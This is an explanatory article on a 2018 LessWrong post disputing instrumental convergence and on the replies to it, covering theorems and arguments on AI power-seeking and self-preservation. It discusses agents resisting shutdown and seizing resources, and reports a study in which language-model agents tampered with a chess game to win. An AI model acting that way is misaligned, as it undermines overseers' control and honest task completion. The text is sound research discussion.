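# "Against Instrumental Convergence": zulupineapple's 2018 LessWrong post and the replies to it

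## What is instrumental convergence, and what did the post say against it?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else, as a traveler buys a plane ticket to reach a destination. The thesis is central to arguments about the risks of advanced AI because it lets people make predictions about a machine without knowing its final goal. It also implies that a harmless final goal gives little protection, since a machine built only to make paperclips would still have reasons to gather materials and to stop people from switching it off.

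zulupineapple (2018) argued in *Against Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis rests on "a false premise that agents must have goals". The short post appeared on January 27, 2018, on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. LessWrong's reference page *Instrumental convergence* (2025) lists it with 11 points, a tally of readers' votes, and 31 comments.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

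The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence before the thesis had a name. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, describes several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to understand and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

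Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, used the example of a chess robot. Once someone turns it off it plays no more chess, so the robot would rate any action that lets this happen very badly. He also argued that almost any system will try to get more space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost any goal. He defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal" by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether engineers build it from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. So the claim covers every architecture, but the definition excludes any system without a goal. The summary in Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, also assumes a goal, since it begins "If your goal is to play good chess".

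The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the name and the usual wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some instrumental aims raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. It discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Each has exceptions; an agent might, for example, change its own goals to convince a trading partner that it will keep a promise. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can pursue an instrumental aim without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

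Suppose, for example, that a machine makes 10 paperclips a day and has 100 days to run. Working steadily, it makes 1,000. If it instead spends the first two days building a second machine, the two make 20 a day for the remaining 98 days, for a total of 1,960. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible should therefore build the second machine. The same plan would be better by the same margin if the goal were staples, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the machines make.

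The same arithmetic gives the agent a reason to preserve itself, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. If someone plans to shut both machines down at the end of day 60, the agent would lose 40 days of production at 20 clips a day. Preventing the shutdown would therefore yield 800 more clips.

With T days left, building the second machine produces more clips only if 20(T − 2) is greater than 10T, which means T must be greater than 4. An agent that wants exactly 50 clips and then stops has no reason to build it. One machine makes 50 clips in five days. Two would finish half a day sooner, even counting the construction, but speed isn't part of the goal, and a shutdown on day 60 would come long after the agent had finished. Bostrom's claim is consistent with both cases, since it covers only a wide range of goals and situations.

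A modest goal does not guarantee modest behavior, however. The 50-clip agent is harmless because it makes its paperclips "and then stops". Bostrom considers an agent that instead maximizes its probability of having made 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for its time, it never has a reason to stop.

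### Utility functions and the VNM theorem

The post's argument depends on a distinction between two ways of having a utility function. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with an even chance of yielding 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, which is higher than that of an action certain to yield 4. A utility maximizer is an agent that works by choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

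Why would anyone expect agents to have such a function? The usual answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947, now known as the VNM theorem. It concerns an agent that ranks gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The ranking must obey four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
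- **Transitivity.** If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

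If the axioms hold, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The proof constructs this function. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Tea gets the number 1 and water gets 0. Coffee's number is the chance of tea in the gamble between tea and water that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure cup of coffee. If that chance is 70%, coffee gets 0.7. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used the proof-checking software Lean 4 to verify that the function exists and is unique in this sense. People accept the mathematics but disagree about what it implies for a real machine.

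Omohundro drew a strong conclusion from a later relative of this theorem. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them where this didn't take too many resources, and would end up behaving like a utility maximizer whatever it had been at first. Bostrom was more guarded about a related case, an agent whose probability estimates are inconsistent. He thought it may lose little by leaving them that way if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker. The 2018 post doesn't answer the self-rewriting argument, which is a gap because the argument describes how a goal-seeking system that is not yet a utility maximizer might become one.

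*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a formal result for systems that already are utility maximizers. It models a universe divided into regions, in which the agent assigns a utility to the state of each region and adds them up. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take, and it picks the strategy with the highest final total. Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that nothing that happens there changes the total, and the region offers what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a plan that gives back whatever resources it uses and produces some new ones. Adding the cheap lunch to a strategy that had left the region alone never lowers the total, provided the plan uses only resources that the strategy wasn't using. If the extra resources make a better strategy possible elsewhere, the agent has a positive reason to take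 them, even if people live in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically easy, and claim to have confirmed Omohundro's and Bostrom's intuitions only "insofar as these simple models apply to reality". They assume an agent that maximizes utility, so a skeptic can accept the proof and still doubt that real systems will resemble that agent.

### The argument of the post

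That is roughly where zulupineapple stands. The post's argument has five steps:

1. The thesis presupposes that agents have goals, and they need not.
2. Utility maximizers do have goals. For most utility functions, they would indeed preserve themselves and gather resources.
3. Perhaps every agent has a utility function in the VNM sense. But a function of that kind merely encodes how the agent decides, and is no simpler than the agent itself, so it is not a goal and no simple conclusion follows from its existence.
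4. Most minds in "mindspace", the post's word for the set of all possible minds, taken as functions or algorithms, share no properties except those that someone selected for.
5. Random searches in mindspace are therefore "relatively safe", even if the minds they turn up are not well aligned, that is, even if those minds don't do what their makers intended.

Despite its title, the post fully accepts in step 2 that "for most utility functions, a utility maximizer would exhibit instrumental convergence". It therefore agrees with both the two-machine sum and the cheap lunch. zulupineapple disputes how many minds such sums apply to.

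*Against Instrumental Convergence* slightly overstates the thesis it criticizes, defining it in the opening sentence as a claim about "every sufficiently intelligent agent". Bostrom's formal statement covers "many" agents. Just before it he writes "almost any", and Omohundro's "of any design" is closer still to the post's version, but LessWrong's reference page describes the claim as one about "a default or a majority of cases, not a universal generalization". A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about "every" agent. In the comments, zulupineapple defended the harder claim that the majority of intelligent agents would not exhibit convergence.

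The reference page suggests a rough test, which is to call a strategy convergent if at least 90% of utility functions favor it, whereas zulupineapple is counting minds. Both sides could be right if 90% of utility functions favored gathering resources but 90% of minds were not utility maximizers. But the page also says that by default "most imaginable agent designs" would pursue the convergent strategy, which the post flatly denies. So the two still disagree, even after one corrects for the word "every".

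The post treats humans as a mixed case. They have goals in the ordinary sense, often to get more of something, such as money, but zulupineapple argues that these explicit goals are only a small fraction of what determines human behavior. On this view, the goals explain why some people accumulate resources, and the other influences explain why nobody has yet "tiled the universe with money". A commenter objected that people want money only as a means, so they would never tile the universe with it. zulupineapple replied that the example "wasn't meant to be entirely serious", but that many people do seem to collect money and then not know what to do with it.

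The argument depends mostly on step 4, which the post illustrates with a paperclip factory. If engineers search for a mind that can run the factory, the post predicts they will find one that runs it well enough to pass their test and no better. There is certainly a possible mind that would run the factory, acquire resources and eventually turn the universe into paperclips. There are also minds that would run the factory and, when they had nothing left to do, shut down, sit in an empty loop, "dream of butter" or write bad Harry Potter fan fiction. All of these minds would pass the test, but the post expects the idle ones to vastly outnumber the expansionist one.

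The bet relies on zulupineapple's idea of intelligence as the ability to solve problems, with agency a separate matter. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A program that ran the factory flawlessly by looking up responses in an enormous table would be intelligent by zulupineapple's definition but hardly at all by Bostrom's. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which machines count as intelligent.

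### What the author was unsure of

The post ends with a list of serious doubts. The author was trying to work out why the threat of AI did not seem as inevitable as some people suggested, and says of the result, "it's a rationalization". The author also admits to knowing little about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, but has the impression that its researchers study utility maximizers and rely on instrumental convergence. That impression is correct for the 2016 paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at MIRI.

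A more serious admission is that the claims about what most minds in mindspace are like are empirical, and zulupineapple has not verified them, "if they are even verifiable". One commenter thought the post basically correct but pointed out that it gives no argument that most minds would behave as described. The author agreed: "I struggled to come up with anything even remotely rigorous". Step 4 is therefore an intuition that the author found close to trivial but could not prove.

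Even if the intuition is sound, a "relatively safe" search becomes risky when repeated many times. If 1% of the minds that pass the factory test would go on to seize resources, one search would be fairly safe, but a hundred independent searches would have about a 63% chance of turning up at least one such mind. The author partly acknowledges this, remarking that it would be "lovely to be certain" that a new mind was not the universe-tiling kind.

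The last caveat is the one that could defeat the argument. Even if utility maximizers are rare among all possible minds, they may be the smallest minds that pass a given test, or have some other property that makes a search find them unusually often. For example, a program that contains a model of a factory and an instruction to pick whatever yields the most paperclips might be much shorter than one that contains the right response to every event in the factory. A search that favors short programs would then keep finding maximizers, however rare they were.

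## Does having a utility function mean having a goal?

The first half of zulupineapple's argument is that an agent can have a utility function without having a goal. A simple construction supports this. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does after each possible history of actions and observations. For any policy, we can define a utility function U that equals 1 for every history in which the agent followed the policy at every step, and 0 for every other history. An agent that follows the policy always scores 1, which is the highest possible score, so it maximizes U whatever the policy is.

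A robot can twitch or stay still at each tick of a clock, and it always twitches. Over three ticks there are eight possible histories. The utility function U gives 1 to the history with three twitches and 0 to the other seven. The robot maximizes U perfectly, but it has no reason to gather metal or guard its power cord. If someone unplugs it after the second tick, it has still done everything its policy required, so it scores 1.

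A small change to the function would alter this. Suppose the function gave one point per twitch, and someone planned to unplug the robot after tick 10. Twitching throughout would earn 10 points. Skipping one twitch to block the unplugging, then twitching until tick 100, would earn 99. An agent that maximized this total would have a reason to protect itself, but the robot just twitches without maximizing the total.

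### Shah's argument and the replies

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a fuller version of this point in December 2018. He was answering "coherence arguments", which hold that a very capable agent will look like a utility maximizer, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, like Omohundro's driver circling between three cities. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, reduces his case to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

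Shah also explained why the VNM theorem is of so little use here. If outcomes are states of the world at a moment, such as being in Memphis, the driver's preferences are inconsistent. If outcomes are whole histories, he may simply prefer the history in which he drives in circles, and then his preferences satisfy the axioms. Shah still thought people would probably build goal-directed AI systems, but that the evidence for this had to come from facts about people and engineering. That is a more modest position than zulupineapple's claim about most possible minds.

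The reply that restates Shah's argument accepts it as technically sound but says it misses a connection: if modeling a system as a utility maximizer is *useful*, the system's behavior will seem goal-directed. U is useless for prediction because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. By contrast, someone who knows only that a chess program plays to win can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen.

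Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that behavior may be consistent with the coherence arguments and yet "discouraged by them". The driver, for example, could become consistent by ranking the cities or by deciding that he enjoys the loop, but only ranking the cities saves fuel that he could use for other things. Others answered Shah that a training process that scores an AI system on results will tend to weed out a taste for going in circles, even though the axioms allow one. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on how people train AI, which is what Shah thought such arguments should rely on.

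*There are no coherence theorems* is more skeptical than Shah. Writers on AI risk often cite theorems as showing that an agent must be representable as maximizing expected utility or else be liable to choose dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The essay argues that no such theorem exists. The VNM theorem certainly isn't one, since it describes agents that obey its axioms and doesn't cover what happens to those that don't.

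### Is the utility function as complex as the agent?

zulupineapple describes the utility functions in question as "no less complex than the agent itself". For U this is correct. Anyone who has the policy can compute U by checking each step against it. Anyone who has U can recover the agent's behavior by trying each action and seeing which one keeps the score at 1. The two descriptions are therefore about equally long, give or take a short program that converts one into the other.

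The claim fails for a chess program that consists of a scoring rule and a general search. The rule (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) fits on one line. The search is longer, and a list of the program's moves in every possible position would be astronomically long. The program also has a utility function of the trivial kind, but the one-line rule is far simpler than the whole program and supports predictions. Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about agents of roughly this sort. The post doesn't contradict itself, because it exempts "agents constructed as utility maximizers" from its argument, but the exemption means that its point about complexity doesn't count against the original thesis.

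No real mind could respond to its surroundings in an arbitrary way that has no such short description. An agent that makes 100 observations, each with ten possible values, faces 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. No machine could store an unrelated response to each sequence, so any real one must generate its behavior from something more compact. This need not be a goal, since the twitching robot has a very short program and no goal.

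A commenter on *Against Instrumental Convergence* agreed with zulupineapple that people overuse the VNM theorem. The commenter's reason was that the theorem describes a single ranking of gambles, but an agent that can modify itself might rank them differently later. Dividing outcomes more finely could perhaps restore a single ranking, for example by counting tea before the modification and tea after it as different outcomes. The commenter suspected that the resulting function would be too detailed to be "super interesting", and with fine enough divisions it would be little better than U. The commenter still considered instrumental convergence a problem for real-world searches.

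Another commenter defended the post by treating a utility function as just "what the thing does in all situations". The commenter argued that computers mostly sit and compute, and that making them more intelligent wouldn't necessarily make them try harder to change the world. zulupineapple was wary of this defense because the programs people run may be a poor guide to what a random search would find.

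The post's human example, that nobody has tiled the universe with money, is harder to interpret. The commenter who objected that money is only a means added that people would tile the universe with happy humans if they could, and that "the problem is that we can't". zulupineapple replied that some people, the author included, would not want to. The universe would stay untiled whether people's motives or their abilities were weak, so the example can't show how large a part explicit goals play in what people do. If people with very different aims all want money as a means, that is what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

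### Do most utility functions lead to convergence?

Whether the post was right to concede this depends on what the utility functions assign numbers to. If each of the twitching robot's eight histories gets a random number, each is equally likely to get the highest. Four of the histories begin with a twitch and four with staying still, so neither first move has an advantage, and there is no convergence across all utility functions over histories like these.

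Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that convergence does appear under more restrictive conditions. Their environment has a finite number of states and actions, with fixed probabilities of moving between states, and rewards depend only on the agent's current state. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that no other policy can beat. The environment also has a symmetry, in that the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, plus some extra ones. Under these conditions, most reward functions favor the action that keeps more options open.

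Suppose a robot can switch itself off forever, or enter a corridor that leads to room A or room B, where it can stay forever. Its goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run, so the corridor's reward doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to being off, being in room A and being in room B. Being off is best in two of them, and entering the corridor is best in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, entering the corridor would be best in 99% of the assignments, because being off is only one of 100 places to end up. The model doesn't include a survival instinct.

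Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well an agent could do on average across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages ½, while an agent that can choose the better of two states averages ⅔. This advantage depends on foresight, because a completely short-sighted robot would compare only the next states, "off" and "corridor", and with random rewards it would be equally likely to prefer either.

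The theorem therefore supports the post's concession, but only for rewards attached to states and for agents that plan perfectly. It also counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, whereas engineers choose which rewards to use. If a reward function gives reward only for being off, switching off is the best action, however many rooms there are. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn.

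Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind don't establish what the case for catastrophic risk needs. He separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He observes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that the step from the first claim to the second usually assumes that agents have goals and optimize for them, an assumption zulupineapple questioned.

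### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the concession differently in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia and grants that she has desires, which the post would not grant for most minds. Her desires assign a number to each way the world might go, including what she does. Gallow draws these numbers at random and independently of one another, with the same average for every world and values above and below it equally likely. He then asks what a rational Sia would probably choose.

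Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. If her desires make option A better than option B, flipping the value of each one around the average turns every like into an equal dislike and makes B better by the same margin. The flipped desires were just as likely as the original ones, so neither option has an advantage, even if A means survival and B means death.

With three or more options, small biases appear. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an action with predictable results. An action certain to lead to one world might be wonderful or terrible, whereas a gamble over many worlds averages their values and so is less often the best choice. In Gallow's example, three actions that differ in predictability have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources is generally more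 predictable, and improving one's own mind may well be less so.

Sequences of choices produce two more biases. First, Sia tends to keep her choices open. Suppose she sees five prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If each is equally likely to be her favorite, there is an 80% chance she will pass up the one she sees on the first day. Second, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep her desires and later choose between a and b, or change them and be certain to choose a. The three possible outcomes are a with her desires kept, b with her desires kept, and a with her desires changed. If each is equally likely to be the one she now prefers, there is a two in three chance she will keep her desires.

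*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this item on Bostrom's list. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This argument seems less damaging to Gallow's version, in which Sia compares whole futures by the desires she has when she chooses.

Keeping choices open can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she is more likely to play. This is consistent with the result of Turner and colleagues, because shutdown closes off options in their model, while the safe choice does so in Gallow's game. Gallow concludes that, in general, Sia is no more likely than not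 to pursue survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false".

Readers of Gallow's draft, which he posted online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, raised two serious objections. One commenter argued that most randomly drawn desires would favor gaining technology and resources early, because these give an agent more control later. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases, since plans that open up more choices are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had "no idea" which would be stronger. The commenter then pointed out that the even odds apply to comparing two complete plans, while the thesis is about how plans begin. If nine of ten plans start by improving technology, either plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the ten starts that way. The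 commenter also proposed a case in which neither bias would apply, a fully predictable world where better technology makes each action more powerful without adding to the number of actions.

The other objection was that desires about similar worlds shouldn't be independent. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably also like one with 1,001, but Gallow's method treats the two desires as unrelated. This excludes the ordinary preference for more of something, which the two-machine calculation depended on.

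Even without that preference, Gallow's own method can favor gathering resources. In the paperclip factory, an agent with one machine can finish with any number of clips from 0 to 1,000, and an agent that builds a second can finish with any number from 0 to 1,960. If each combination of a plan and a final count is treated as one world, and the agent's desire for each world is drawn at random, building is the best choice about 66% of the time, because the agent builds the second machine in 1,961 worlds and doesn't in 1,001. This advantage comes only from the possible results that the second machine adds, so it would vanish in a decision where gathering resources added none.

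## How much planning does an agent need before the thesis applies?

In the best objection in the comments on *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter argued that the thesis applies to roughly anything that does "something like backchaining in its thinking", which means reasoning backward from a wanted outcome to the steps that would bring it about. This objection doesn't depend on utility functions. Someone who wants to be in Rome on Friday can work back to a Thursday flight, then to a ticket, then to the money for the ticket, without putting a number on every possible outcome.

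The commenter suggested that a program that reasons this way may recognize that power would let it choose from a much larger set of outcomes. Most of those outcomes would require power, so the program would probably end up seeking power, however it made its decisions. Suppose a factory program can bring about 20 outcomes with the equipment it has, and another 180 if it first takes over the local power station. If it is equally likely to choose any of the 200, there is a 90% chance that its plan begins with taking over the power station. The commenter offered this only as a "poor intuitionistic proof". Its weak point is the assumption of equal odds, because a program that engineers built to make paperclips won't choose outcomes at random.

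The commenter also expected backchaining to be common, because it is "damn useful". When a task is too big for a table of responses, a system that reasons about causes can learn more from the same data. Researchers were also already building planning into their systems. The commenter then cited an argument by "Paul", presumably the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that random searches favoring short programs would mostly return consequentialists, agents that choose actions for their results. If so, the last caveat in zulupineapple's post, that maximizers might be the smallest minds able to pass a test, is close to the truth. The comment links to this argument but doesn't explain it.

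### zulupineapple's replies

zulupineapple first answered that a machine's understanding of consequences "implies nothing about the behavior of this machine". A paperclip maker might understand that destroying the Earth could yield paperclips, care little about humans, and still not do it.

This is true of understanding alone. A weather model predicts storms without acting on them. But the objection concerns programs that use their predictions to decide what to do. If the paperclip maker always takes the action it predicts will yield the most paperclips, and it predicts that this action is destroying the Earth, then it will destroy the Earth unless something else in its design prevents this. Its design might limit it to a fixed list of actions or make it stop at the first plan that is good enough. So harmless planners are possible, but the reply gives no reason to think they are typical.

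zulupineapple's next point was that the commenter had one design in mind, a machine that picks a goal, finds the best plan for reaching it and carries out the plan. Other designs are possible, and a program that solved hard problems without predicting the future at all would still be intelligent. The commenter replied that the argument needed less than this, only an AI that "implicitly moves toward an imagined realizable future".

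When someone asked how common the alternatives were, zulupineapple declined to guess how many random programs "make explicit predictions about the future to reach their goals", saying it could be 1% or 99%. Zulupineapple's claim was that a random program is unlikely to have the "motivational structure" that leads to convergence, whether or not it makes such predictions. This is a large concession, because a program that makes such predictions already has most of what the objection requires. If the figure could be 99%, the post's claim about most minds is far from obvious.

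In the last reply, zulupineapple took the objection to mean that the world has many dangerous states and few safe ones, so powerful agents would drift toward danger "in the spirit of entropy". That seemed reasonable to zulupineapple for agents that already had power, but acquiring a dangerous amount, zulupineapple thought, is "hard work and won't happen by accident".

Bostrom accepts part of this. He writes that agents that can't easily acquire resources, or turn them into something useful, may often find that doing so isn't worthwhile. But a planner that acquired power would do so on purpose. Suppose that seizing power takes 20 correct steps in a row, with five options at each step. A program that chose at random would succeed about once in 95 trillion attempts. A capable planner that wanted something that required those steps would work out what they were. The difficulty of seizing power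 therefore protects people much less from agents that plan well than from weak or aimless ones.

zulupineapple also considered a milder possibility, in which weak agents slowly and unknowingly make the world more dangerous. The reply accepts that this is probably true but says it is probably harmless "if humans retain some control". People who worry about instrumental convergence doubt that humans would retain it.

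### Between a formless program and a planner

Another comment asked how far one can weaken the requirement that an agent look like a utility maximizer before the thesis stops applying. Convergence must begin somewhere between a "formless program" and one that "selects preferred imagined futures", and the commenter suspected that backchaining alone might be enough. LessWrong's reference page *Instrumental convergence* similarly defines a strategy as instrumental when an agent selects it because the agent expects it to achieve some later state. The twitching robot doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't form expectations.

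Alexander Turner, who led the work on the 2019 theorem about optimal policies, later found a much weaker condition. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that the agent does as well as possible with the condition that its decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

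Their first example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three endings. Pac-Man can turn left and die at once, or turn right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. They compare four ways of choosing:

| How the program chooses | How often Pac-Man survives |
|---|---|
| It picks the ending with the highest utility | In 4 of the 6 ways to assign three different utilities |
| It picks one of the three endings at random | Two times in three, whatever the utilities |
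| It reads a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only on 1 | On 5 of the 6 settings |
| It always picks death | Never |

All of these procedures are retargetable except the last, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn". Their main theorem covers procedures that can be redirected in several ways. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and no two of these rearrangements coincide, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In Pac-Man, n is 2 for the program that maximizes utility, because whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival the better choice.

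A second game, Montezuma's Revenge, helps show where convergence begins. The player explores a temple full of traps and has five possible first actions. Suppose four lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe. A program that picks its first action at random will die four times in five. Another program picks a final screen at random from those it could reach after 1,000 steps, then takes the actions that lead there. It will usually climb down, because a living character can reach far more screens than a dead one. Neither program has any preferences, but the second survives because it selects outcomes and can reach them. Turner and Tadepalli make the same distinction between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

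zulupineapple's typical mind resembles the first program. If most possible minds are like random turns of the wheel, the post is right that they won't gather resources. But engineers want systems that can get to a destination, and they want to be able to choose it. An AI system that can do many tasks is useful partly because people can redirect it.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will therefore be more retargetable. The algorithm DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to the rewards could redirect it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explored much better. Turner and Tadepalli give a similar explanation for why AI agents in 2022 were not dangerous. The agents couldn't yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. On this account, the hard work that zulupineapple mentioned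 gives less protection as AI improves.

The paper acknowledges that the theorem has limits. It doesn't apply to stubborn systems, and it is less worrying for systems that people can redirect only from one action to another. Like the 2019 theorem, it doesn't account for which settings engineers would choose. Thorstad also objects to the large gap between a tendency to stay alive in Pac-Man and a tendency to take over the world.

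### Turner on how an AI picks its plans

Turner returned to the subject in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. He was answering people who say the danger lies in the space of possible plans, whatever the AI is like. Rob Bensinger, for example, had argued in 2023 that if someone picked a plan at random, weighted by length, from all those that would achieve a very ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone.

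Turner replied that Bensinger's claim differs from instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence holds that most goals favor similar actions, while Bensinger claims that most successful plans for a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence" and argues that both claims depend on assumptions about how an AI selects its plans.

Suppose that the plan most likely to achieve some invention has a 95% chance of success but endangers people, while the best safe plan has an 85% chance. The ten-point difference is the "alignment tax", the amount by which staying safe lowers the chance of success. Its size depends on facts about the world. An AI that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose the dangerous one, while an AI that excludes dangerous plans will accept the 85% chance. If no safe plan could work at all, the task itself would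 be dangerous, but Turner doesn't take Bensinger to be claiming this.

This supports zulupineapple's first reply. A machine can find a dangerous plan and still not choose it, so predicting what it will do requires some idea of how it chooses. But Turner says explicitly that he isn't arguing that AI is safe. His theorems also extend convergence well beyond utility maximizers, the agents the post tried to confine it to. They cover some agents that settle for a good enough outcome, as the post expects most minds to do.

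Turner's argument is also a problem for the post's claim about "most minds", because "most" depends on how one samples them. A commenter had raised this in 2018. zulupineapple answered that the sampling method hardly mattered, but that a rigorous version would start with all programs, weight them by length, and keep those that passed a fairly simple test, such as classifying a set of cat pictures. Bensinger used nearly the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. He sampled plans instead of programs, but the more important difference is probably that his test was harder. A program can sort cat pictures without affecting anything else, whereas a plan for a major technological advance has to change much of the world. The post's prediction is therefore more plausible for easy tasks than for ambitious ones.

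One commenter on Turner's post thought that the space of possibilities could still be a good first explanation. In the commenter's example, an open sliding door connects two containers of gas. Someone who closes the door won't end up with nearly all the gas on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles put it there. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door at the right moments could do better, but the simple explanation isn't wrong just because such a device is possible. The commenter left open whether the same is true of AI. The analogy seems weakest where engineers deliberately train systems to avoid dangerous plans, because gas particles don't undergo any similar training.

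### The chess program and the chess robot

zulupineapple's most concrete counterexample was a chess program that imagines winning and searches for ways to do it. Instrumental convergence would seem to predict that the program would resist shutdown, try to get more computing power, or drug or hack its opponent. But its designers can easily limit the search to chess moves. In a position with 30 legal moves the program compares 30 options, and none of them is to stop someone from reaching the off switch. The program plans, and may even maximize utility, without doing any of the things that the thesis predicts.

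A commenter replied that such a program would show convergence within chess. If a plan was useful for many other plans on the board, the program would often carry it out. Winning material is an example, since an extra rook helps with almost any attack. On this view, the program is harmless because it models only chess, while a dangerous program would model the physical world.

No one in the thread mentions Omohundro, whose chess robot example in a 2008 talk leads to the opposite conclusion. In 2016 he reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why such a robot would protect itself.

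The logic is simple, but it depends on a fact about the world, that "being turned off means that you play no chess". Omohundro's robot has to represent this fact and be able to act on it. zulupineapple's program can do neither, so the two predictions are compatible. But the program counts against Omohundro's broader claim that his argument covers systems of any design. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and getting better at chess has not led them to resist their operators.

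*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, makes the case against Omohundro more strongly. It argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space people defined for it, so pursuing them outside that space is "impossible by definition". This is persuasive for a program that searches over chess moves. The obvious objection, which the essay recognizes, is that other programs have wider search spaces. A program that runs a paperclip factory has to account for suppliers, electricity and staff, and nobody can list its safe options as neatly as the rules of chess list legal moves. zulupineapple admitted that this kind of restriction "isn't very reliable", especially outside games.

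Even a narrow program can have effects that its model leaves out. A chess search that uses up a computer's memory may cause the operating system to close other programs, which frees memory for a deeper search. A program that learned from its results could in principle come to favor positions that cause this, without representing the other programs.

Language models are a better test of the commenter's distinction, because their training covers far more than chess. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told language-model agents to win against a chess engine. Some tampered with the game instead of winning by legal moves. Models trained to reason at length often did this without prompting, while others did it only after being told that normal play would not work. Such tampering is close to hacking the opponent, which zulupineapple had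 listed among the things a chess program would not do. The result shows that a goal as narrow as winning at chess doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within the rules when it has other options. It isn't clear evidence of instrumental convergence, because cheating at one game is a shortcut to one goal and the agents weren't gathering resources or protecting themselves.

### The Riemann hypothesis

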